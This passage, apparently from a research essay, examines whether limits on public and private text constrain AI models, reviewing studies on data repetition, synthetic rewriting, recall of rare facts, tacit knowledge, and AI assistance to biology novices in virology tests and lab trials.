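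Diffusion models are less efficient when text is plentiful. In a companion paper, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the same group found that for a given amount of computing, diffusion models do best with two to five times as much text as ordinary models. The group also used a fitted formula to predict that a model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over 1 trillion tokens before getting worse, but did not train such a model.

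Most of diffusion models' advantage seems to come from hiding tokens, which makes memorisation harder, and ordinary models can get a similar benefit in other ways. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that ordinary models do as well or better with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Xu and colleagues found much the same with models of 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, effectively a tie because the measurement method can overstate a diffusion model's loss. Hiding some of the ordinary model's input tokens as well still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

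### Text rewritten by a model

A rewritten document gives a model the same content in different words, which should teach it more than an exact repeat. This is hard to measure because the rewriting model may know things that are not in the document. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, largely removed that possibility by training a model on 5 billion tokens of educational web text and having it rewrite the same documents as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical explanations. The only outside help was 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model, which taught the rewriting model to follow the instructions.

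A new model of the same size then trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, it reached a lower loss than the best model trained on the originals alone. The best share of rewrites grew with the computing budget. For the largest model, it rose from 13 percent at a budget equivalent to three passes over the originals to 71 percent at twenty-four passes. On question-answering tests, though, models trained on the originals alone did better at budgets of up to six passes.

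Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, went further and trained the rewriter, rewarding text that was well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model being trained on it. Whenever that model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter to focus on what the model had not yet learned, and produced a new batch. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 4 billion tokens of original text, this method was worth 3.4 times as much fresh text as repeating the original, measured by performance on nine tests. For smaller models, it was worth 3.4 to 8.6 times as much.

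The largest of these models averaged 58.6 percent, against 57.8 percent for a model trained on the same total number of tokens, all of them fresh. It did better on tests in question form but worse on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Many of the rewrites were questions with answers, so some of the measured saving may come from practice with the format of the tests.

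| Method | Largest models | Distinct text | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 8.7 billion parameters | 44 billion tokens | Loss 0.5% above that of fresh text |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling (Kim and colleagues) | Five of 1.4 billion | 200 million | 3.75 times the text |
| Hidden input tokens, added to strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 200 to 400 million | 1.3 times the text |
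| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | 10 billion | Overtakes an ordinary model |
| Rewrites by a model trained on the same text (Roberts and colleagues) | 3 billion | 5 billion | Lower loss than repetition |
| Rewrites by a specially trained rewriter (Yu and Xiong) | 2 billion | 4 billion | 3.4 times the value of repetition |

None of these measurements comes from a frontier-scale model. The largest disclosed training sets have over 30 trillion tokens, about 700 times as much text as the largest experiment in the table used and 150,000 times as much as the smallest. Multiplying the savings together would also overstate the total, because several of the methods reduce the same overfitting.

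Reflection, Microsoft AI and Arcee already use repetition or synthetic text in large models. Their choices suggest that the methods are worthwhile at that scale, but don't show how much human text they save. Roberts and colleagues came closest to a large controlled test of rewriting. They trained a 22-billion-parameter model on data that was 32 percent rewritten text, and it predicted general web text better than a model of the same size trained only on originals. But they had plenty of original text for that run, relied on an outside rewriter, and used about 1/50,000 of the computing that went into Grok 4.

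### Model collapse

When each generation of models trains on the output of the last, the text can become narrower and less accurate, an effect known as model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 100,000 mentions a particular fault in a nickel alloy. Even if a model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 100,000 new documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fault. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents can't learn about the fault, and neither can any model after it. Specialised knowledge is rare in public text, so collapse would destroy it early.

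The outcome of training on model-written text depends on whether the original human text is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analyses this mathematically for linear models, which are far simpler than language models. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the output is added to the earlier data, including the original human data, the error never exceeds a fairly small limit. Kim and colleagues saw no collapse in a single generation of real language models. They trained a new model of 300 million parameters on a mix of the original human text and text written by an earlier model of the same size, and the new model did better than the earlier one.

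The accuracy of the synthetic text matters too. Before special training, the rewriter that Yu and Xiong used was faithful to its source in only 35 percent of the documents it converted into a new format, and most of the rest contained wrong or unsupported answers. Training raised the figure to 96 percent. In one experiment, removing the reward for faithfulness reduced the gain over repetition from 5.2 times to 2.1 times.

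A developer that keeps its old web archives and checks its synthetic text can avoid the conditions that cause model collapse. Model-written text that other people post online is harder to manage because it isn't labeled. Old archives don't cover recent events and discoveries, and for these a crawler may find many machine-written versions of a report but few of the human originals.

### Facts that the text does not contain

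Rewriting can appear to add knowledge when the rewriter was trained on more text than the model that learns from its rewrites. When Roberts and colleagues used an outside rewriter, the best share of rewrites in the training data for mathematics and code eventually reached 100 percent. They point out that this rewriter had trained on better mathematics and code than their web text contained. The extra knowledge therefore came from other text that somebody had already collected, and a company that has used all public text has no such text left to use.

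A model can still infer consequences that appear in no document, for example by combining a paper on how Inconel melts with another on how it cracks. Repeated training passes and good rewrites make this more likely because the model learns both papers more thoroughly. They can also help it retain a table of laser settings that appears in only one thesis. But neither paper contains an engine maker's record of what happened when its powder supplier changed. If the result depends on an impurity that nobody outside the firm has measured, rereading or rewriting the papers will not reveal it.

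## How models learn specialised knowledge that few documents contain

Public text contains a lot of specialised knowledge that appears in only a few documents. Suppose one thesis gives good laser settings for an unusual nickel alloy and a few papers repeat them. An engineer who reads the thesis once can use the settings the next day, but a model that trains on them a few times among trillions of tokens often can't recall them. Forethought gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind almost all language models. Today's models understand it because they trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, and the paper that introduced it contributed very little.

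### Accuracy and the number of documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question. For a question about which city Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

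People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Researchers also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once on the same collection without any documents that matched a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many matches, but barely changed it on those with few, because the model trained on the full collection had mostly not learned those answers either.

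Larger models recall more rare facts, but the improvement is slow. Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend and estimated that matching people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, a million times the size of a trillion-parameter model. They also doubted that gathering more general text would help much, because facts that were rare in one of the five text collections they compared were nearly always rare in the others.

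### What it takes to store a fact

With real text, nobody knows exactly how often a model has been trained on a given fact, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They measured knowledge in bits. A birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possibilities contains log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date took up about eight parameters. A model trained on each fact 100 times stored only about 1 bit per parameter.

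By this measure, a large model has plenty of capacity for a firm's records. The engine maker's 10,000 test reports contain 50 million tokens. Even at a generous 10 bits of new information per token, they would fill 250 million parameters, or 1/4,000 of a trillion-parameter model. The number of times each fact appears in training is a tighter limit, especially when other text competes for the model's capacity. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Developers can reduce this loss by marking good sources. Putting the equivalent of a website's name in front of each useful passage cut the 20-fold loss to twofold.

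Varied wording also matters. In an earlier part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people. It learned to recite the biographies but could not answer questions about the people, even after training on questions about half of them. Another part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023) on knowledge manipulation, reports that accuracy rose from 9.7 percent with one biography per person to 96.6 percent with five that differed in wording and sentence order. The model attached each fact to the person's name when the wording varied. Otherwise, it spread the fact across the whole passage and could not retrieve it when asked about the person.

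Suppose a thousand public documents state a fact about Inconel 718, while five state a similar fact about an unusual alloy. If accuracy rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in documents, BLOOM's results imply about 45 percent accuracy for the common fact and 22 percent for the rare one. Four training passes would expose the model to the common fact 4,000 times, in up to a thousand wordings, but to the rare fact only 20 times. Reaching 1,000 exposures to the rare fact would take 200 passes over its five documents. The developer could instead have a model write 200 different versions of each document and train on each once, which gives the same number of exposures in far more varied wording.

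### Rare facts in current models

Models have improved greatly since BLOOM, but a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, concludes that they persistently fail on rare and specialised knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,311 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among the 93 open models of known size, the number of parameters explained 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. New models scored no higher than old ones of the same size, whereas on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions that reward reasoning, models of a fixed size improved by about two percentage points a month over a similar period. Li explains that better training can compress a skill into fewer parameters, but a model has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a club was founded. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters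 could not reliably name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work if the scientist had 10 to 50 citations.

Some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge are failures of recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the article up to where the fact appears and having it continue the text or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the article, in different wordings and in both directions (for example, which band first played at the Boardwalk club, and where Oasis played its first gig). The best models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not reliably recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking first. Rare facts were only slightly less likely to be stored than popular ones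 but were much harder to recall. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly.

More documents may be unnecessary for those facts. But Wikipedia is a favourable case. Developers value it and other sites copy it, so even its obscure facts appear many times in training data. A fact that appears only in a single thesis is more like the facts needed for the hardest questions in Li's test.

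Models also tend to recall only part of what the sources contain. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) covers 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which documents give different accounts. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to more than 97 percent of the questions, but the best open model gave the complete set of answers to only 52 percent. An engineer who asks a model for a safe range of laser power could get one paper's range without learning that another paper gives a different one.

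### Rewriting a small collection

A firm that wants a model to learn its own documents can generate many different texts about the same facts, like those that already exist online for popular subjects. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tested this on 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their program, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then picks two or three of them and has the model explain how they are related in that document. A document with 30 listed items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so even a short article can yield a lot of varied text.

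EntiGraph used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Yang and colleagues then gave Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, further training on this text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles without giving it the articles. Its accuracy rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Training on the original articles lowered its accuracy slightly, and plain paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph's text. GPT-4 scored 51.3 percent without the articles, below the trained Llama 3, so the improvement probably came mostly from the articles and not from what GPT-4 already knew.

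Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which knowledge is a network of relations between items:

accuracy ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here t is the amount of rewritten text, p is the share of relations that the documents state, and C reflects the additional share that a reader could work out by linking stated ones. Each μₖ is the proportion of relations learned at speed aₖ. If one page of a report names the supplier of a powder batch and another gives that supplier's oxygen levels, a rewrite can state the batch's likely oxygen level. As t grows, accuracy levels off at p + C.

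In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to study each document, for example by drawing up a timeline, inventing an analogy or quizzing itself. On obscure questions answerable from Wikipedia, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 16 percent after repeated training on the relevant articles and 66 percent after training on its own study material. The higher score matched that of the model without this extra training when it was given the right article.

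At first, when the researchers added 16 times as many articles, the model recalled much less from the original ones. They largely solved this by changing the parameters faster during training and mixing in much more ordinary text. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of study material produced from all of Wikipedia, and it beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions. The smaller model did this without any private data, because its training made better use of text that every AI company already had.

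Rewriting a firm's records should be affordable. At EntiGraph's ratio of 350 rewritten tokens per original token, the engine maker's reports would become 17.5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the size of the largest disclosed training sets. Larger models need less rewritten text. In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model with 14 billion parameters needed about 100 rewritten tokens per original token to match retrieval, while one with 1.7 billion needed about 800.

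### Supplying the documents at the time of use

If a firm instead lets a model retrieve its documents, the frequency problem mostly disappears, because one copy of a fact is enough. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models the right paragraph raised accuracy most on rare facts. The firm can also correct or withdraw a document without retraining the model, and its staff can check an answer against the page it came from.

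In the EntiGraph experiment, the original Llama model reached 60.4 percent accuracy with retrieval alone. Training alone gave 56.2 percent, and combining the two gave 62.6 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.1 percent when it had the whole relevant article. The strength of the model therefore mattered much more than the choice between training and retrieval. A firm may get better answers by giving its files to a leading general model than by training a small model of its own.

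Training has since become more competitive with retrieval. Han and colleagues found that accuracy with earlier rewriting methods levelled off below that of retrieval, but kept rising when they mixed rewritten documents with questions and answers. The questions seem to teach the model how to recall what it has stored, since even questions about unrelated medical records helped it learn from fiction. Across three collections and two models, training beat retrieval in five of six cases, by a relative average of 2.6 percent. Combining the two beat retrieval alone by 9.1 percent.

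Retrieval still works better when an answer requires calculation from exact figures. On FinanceBench, which contains questions about companies' financial filings, Lin and colleagues' trained model got 27 percent right overall, while the untrained model got 44 percent when given the relevant documents in its input. FinanceBench was also the only test on which retrieval beat Han and colleagues' approach.

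Looking things up works less well when the useful knowledge is a pattern across many documents. Suppose cracks appear only when powder from one supplier goes into two particular machines in humid weather. This pattern isn't in any single report, so a search for the cause of the cracks may return eight reports that each give a different, wrong cause. The engineer can't give the model all 10,000 reports either, because they total 50 million tokens, fifty times what a model with room for a million tokens can read at once. An AI agent can overcome much of this by searching repeatedly, taking notes, or writing a program that tabulates all the reports. But it has to look for the pattern in the first place, and it starts again on the next task unless someone saves its notes. Training could in principle lead the model to consider the pattern whenever it diagnoses a crack, though these experiments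 tested questions about documents, not engineering judgement.

### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, a financial data company with forty years of archives, should have been well placed to show whether private text gives a model a lasting advantage. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters that the company built from a collection of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training at $2.67 million. BloombergGPT did better than earlier general models on financial tasks, sometimes by a wide margin.

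OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's results with those Bloomberg had published. The table also includes the best of three older general models and a small model trained specifically for each task.

| Task (score out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Best older general model | Small model for the task |
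|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial posts and news (FiQA) | 75 | 88 | 53 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 79 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Calculating answers from company reports (ConvFinQA) | 43 | 76 | 36 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT in three of the four comparisons, most clearly on the task that needed the most reasoning. BloombergGPT did better at finding names, but this is weak evidence that financial data helped, because an older general model did just as well. Small models trained on labelled examples beat GPT-4 on two tasks, which suggests that a modest amount of the right data can help more than a large archive if the task is narrow and doesn't change.

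The case was a weak test of whether private data matters, though it is often used as evidence that it does not. Pages that Bloomberg collected from the web made up 42 percent of the training text, and its own news and analysis only 0.7 percent. The tests in the table were also public, so they could not measure knowledge that only Bloomberg had. The comparison does show that the lead from financial text was small enough for a stronger general model to overtake at once.

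### General and specialist models in medicine

Newer results from medicine mostly follow this pattern. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), which covers 38 models, the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 percent, well ahead of the best medical model. The 27-billion-parameter medical model MedGemma scored 5.9 percent, about the same as Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. General models also outperformed the strongest medical ones on *PsychiatryBench* (2025).

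These comparisons put small specialist models against much larger general ones. *Medmarks* (2026) offers a fairer test by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from, and the medical versions did better on most of the datasets. Medical training therefore helps a model of a given size, but a developer can often gain more by starting with a stronger model. That approach may have limits, since *LiveClin* (2026) reports that newer general models did not reliably reason better about clinical cases than older ones, and that the best model still trailed chief physicians.

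In one of the most realistic comparisons, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), nearly 150 specialists compared answers to doctors' questions without knowing which system had written them. They rated OpenEvidence, a specialist tool that answers with references to medical literature, as more accurate, more useful and better sourced than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users. An earlier comparison that took its questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT found the general tools better. General models also beat OpenEvidence and another specialist tool, UpToDate Expert AI, in a 2025 study cited in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026).

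The winner may therefore depend on whose users ask the questions. OpenEvidence's win also doesn't show that its makers had better training data, since it may have won by searching better sources. A rival could match that advantage by licensing the same sources, unless their owners refuse.

### Rivals with different private holdings

The largest AI companies own very different data. xAI can draw on posts from the social network X, and Tencent runs WeChat, China's main messaging app, while Anthropic has no comparable platform. Yet their models got similar scores in Li's test of obscure facts. xAI's Grok-4 answered 76.6 percent correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 75.1 percent with thinking enabled, Tencent's Hy3 Preview 74.1 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro 77.0 percent. These scores suggest that posts and messages don't give a model a large advantage in general knowledge.

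Companies whose models score similarly could still have data of different value. A company with poorer data can make up for it with more computing power and a larger model, and size is the best predictor of the score in this test. Companies may also buy the same datasets, and privacy rules may keep them from training on their users' messages. Some models refuse to answer when they are unsure, which lowers their scores. Li thinks this is why Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 percent, less than versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7.

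Companies might also copy each other by training on the outputs of rivals' models. Private data could then be valuable even if models score similarly, because its benefits would spread to rivals. Li looked for copying by checking whether pairs of models gave the same wrong answers to obscure questions, which independently trained models almost never do. The typical overlap between models from different companies was zero. However, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36 to 50 percent of its errors with each of several other companies' models, and GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer to about 8 of the 21 questions that both got wrong. Li considers 21 questions too few to rule out an innocent explanation. For example, both models could have learned the same mistake from the same web page.

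The test also could not show whether a company's model had learned something from private engineering files, because Li drew most of the harder questions from public databases of places, institutions and researchers. Measuring that requires adding an organisation's records to a fixed model and testing it on the organisation's own problems. Chip designers have tried this with their internal documents, and drug companies have tried it with pooled experimental data.

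## Expertise that practitioners have not written down

If an engine maker gave an AI company all its files, the AI company would still lack whatever the engineers know but never recorded. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made this kind of knowledge famous in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how.

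Polanyi traced the difficulty to how attention works. Someone who recognises a face relies on the shape of the nose and the distance between the eyes, but attends only to whose face it is. People can describe what they attend to, but may be unsure or entirely unaware of what they rely on. Focusing on one detail doesn't help, because the detail then loses the meaning it had as part of the whole.

### Copying a laser

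In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, although many papers were available and several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

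Some of the missing knowledge was secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and competing universities tended to answer visitors' questions without volunteering anything. In other cases the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that it had to be very exact. One team found such electrodes impossible to make, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Two other teams built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly from templates and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

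Collins acknowledged that the case suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and physicists had not learned the relevant skills in training. Later articles were more helpful, and one included scale drawings and part numbers. So the study is good evidence that the early papers were not enough, but weaker evidence that no paper could have been enough.

Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations in a sapphire crystal die away (Collins, 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*). A Glasgow team succeeded in 1999, after one exchange of visits had failed and a Russian physicist had returned for another week. One of the Glasgow physicists then repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present, so the skill had passed from person to person even though no written account had been enough to teach it.

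### Asking, recording and practising

Collins defines tacit knowledge as anything scientists can pass on in person but can't, or don't, set out in words, formulae or diagrams. How an AI company could obtain this knowledge depends on why it is unwritten.

Expertise often goes unwritten because nobody has bothered to write it down, or because its owner prefers to keep it private. In such cases asking is enough, if the expert is willing to answer and the questioner knows what to ask. An engineer, for example, could say in a minute which powder supplier causes problems. Collins points out that in a new and difficult experiment, the questioner often doesn't know what to ask, and the expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear. They usually find out by watching each other work.

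Other knowledge is hard to put into words but easy to show, such as how a melt looks when it is about to go wrong. If a firm keeps video and sensor readings of each 3D print, along with what later happened to the part, a person or a model can learn the pattern without anyone having to describe it. Recordings of experts at work can also capture habits that the experts don't know they have.

Bodily skill takes practice, which was Bezos's point about the gymnast. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) calls this skill somatic tacit knowledge and notes that written tests generally miss it. A language model has no hands to practise with, but AGI concerns intellectual work, and a technician can do the manual work. Engineers can also build a skill into a machine. For example, a welder guides a torch by feel, but a metal printer moves its laser according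 to settings that anyone can copy.

### Whether text must leave it out

The argument against text-trained models is that no amount of text can give them tacit knowledge, because tacit knowledge is by definition not in text. Olvera applies this to biology in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and that reading the whole internet can't replace it.

The weak point in this argument is the inference that text can't contain knowledge people can't state. Collins's example of the deepest kind of tacit knowledge is the ability to speak grammatically, which people have without knowing how they do it. He thought people could pass it on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models now write grammatically, and they learned to do so mostly from ordinary sentences whose writers could not have stated the rules.

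Practical know-how could leave similar traces. For example, one scientist might report a strange result on a forum, another might mention its cause in a thesis, and a third might warn about it in a patent. None of them would have written the guide a newcomer needs, but a model trained on all three texts may be able to give the advice. In a paper on biological weapons, Revill and Jefferson argue that communications technology has already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

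However, text rarely indicates how hard to press with a scraper, whereas every sentence is an example of grammar. A habit shared by three people in one workshop may leave no trace in public text. Researchers therefore can't determine what models lack from the definition of tacit knowledge and have to test the models.

### Questions that are hard to look up

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) to measure the kind of advice that scientists usually get from colleagues. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, and the task is to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio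 dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

In the version given to both experts and models, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the respondent must pick all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. The experts answered only questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

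Zhang, Knight and colleagues later gave the test to novices with and without AI (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, took the study's written tests, so the novices' scores are rough estimates.

| Who answered | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Novices with web search (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% |
| Virologists, in their own specialities (SecureBio) | 22.1% |
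| Novices with web search and AI (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (SecureBio) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (SecureBio) | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 (SecureBio) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version of April 2026 (SecureBio) | 52.0% |

The model o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored all of them, and GPT-5.5 later did the same.

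The experts scored low even though they do get experiments to work. One likely reason is that they could not consult colleagues, their usual source of help, during the test. The SecureBio virologist who described the results recalled taking such problems to several colleagues as a doctoral student. The test therefore compares a model with one isolated virologist, which is a lower standard than a whole laboratory. Another likely reason is that the official answer to each question is the consensus of a few specialists, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. Difficult images are not the main reason, because Reflection AI gives almost the same expert score, 21.1 percent, for the text-only questions.

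SecureBio thinks the models do well because they have combined information scattered across papers, forums and patents, which amounts to consulting hundreds of specialists. This is plausible but unproven, since the models could also be reasoning their way to the answers from textbook biology. Retraining the models without the relevant documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia, would distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, models with no access to virologists' laboratories could supply much of what the virologists regarded as unwritten expertise.

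### Novices in a laboratory

In a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher wrote that such scores did not show whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The researcher had helped run a randomised trial of this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 had only the internet. They worked for eight weeks towards set goals, without instructions or human help.

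The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks modelled on virology research. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

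The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. When they later pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI therefore probably gave a small benefit and is unlikely to have given a very large one.

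The trial also cast doubt on the common belief that novices need a mentor to acquire tacit knowledge. Mentors traditionally teach biologists to grow cells, and the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult, but 55 percent of the internet-only group and 69 percent of the AI group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. These videos are public, but a model trained only on text can't learn from them.

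Poor manual skill doesn't explain all the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab*, reexamined the AI group's chats and notebooks for one of the harder tasks, which began with a choice of materials and method that required no handwork. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 (21 percent) finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could work, which raises the success rate in the handwork to 41 percent. This may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. The models had frequently given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

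### Answering a question and doing the work

The two sets of results are compatible because a test question leaves out much of the work. The virologist who wrote the question had already noticed that something was wrong and decided which facts and which image a reader would need. A novice at the bench has to do this before asking for help, and then has to recognise a bad answer and put a good one into practice. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells.

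Zhang and colleagues found part of the same gap in a study without laboratory work. Novices using AI beat experts on three of the four written tests that had expert scores, but the models alone often beat the novices using them, so some of the models' knowledge did not reach the users.

Whether the failures support the claim that withheld knowledge limits AI depends on which of these steps caused them. Private records might help if models gave bad advice because public text lacks the relevant know-how, but they would help much less if novices asked poor questions or had unsteady hands. The reanalysis suggests that bad advice was partly responsible. However, newer models have corrected some of that advice, and no one has shown that they had access to more laboratories' private records.

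### Expert research

Neither study can show whether models have the tacit knowledge that leading researchers use. The virology test includes only questions whose answers other specialists accepted, so it excludes tricks known to a single laboratory and problems nobody has solved. The trial tested beginners on established techniques. AI might help trained scientists more, because they already have the manual skill and are more likely to spot bad advice. It might also help them less, if they already know everything the model could contribute.

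More direct evidence is mixed. In another test, on advanced biology that only a handful of people know, GPT-5.5 scored 53 percent. SecureBio also gave the model the aim and available samples of a real project, and the experiments it proposed largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. This is a single anecdote, but the model can't have copied the plan from a paper. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory.

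*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) came closer to testing expert judgement. Its 20 tasks were built from a biology laboratory's records that models were unlikely to have seen online. An AI agent received the records available on the day of a real decision and had to choose the next experiment. Reilly and colleagues then marked its choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the criteria. The scores may understate the agents' ability, because the team reworked tasks that had proved too easy, and an experiment the laboratory did not choose could have been just as good.

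The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely picked the right next step. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge but didn't recognize which fact mattered. Published papers may be a poor place to learn this judgment, because they present a finished argument and mostly leave out failed experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly notes that existing tests use images selected for papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. A laboratory's own records contain more of the failed experiments and doubtful results, but they may also leave out the reasons for decisions.

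## Engineering design, where little of the working record is public

Engineers designing an engine bracket write down what load it must carry and how much it may weigh, draw several designs, simulate them, print prototypes, record how these crack, and revise the drawings. Firms publish very little of this work. An outsider may find a patent, a data sheet and perhaps a conference paper, but not the rejected designs, the failed tests or the reasons for each revision. Those records would show a model how engineers get from a requirement to a part that works.

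### Software and hardware

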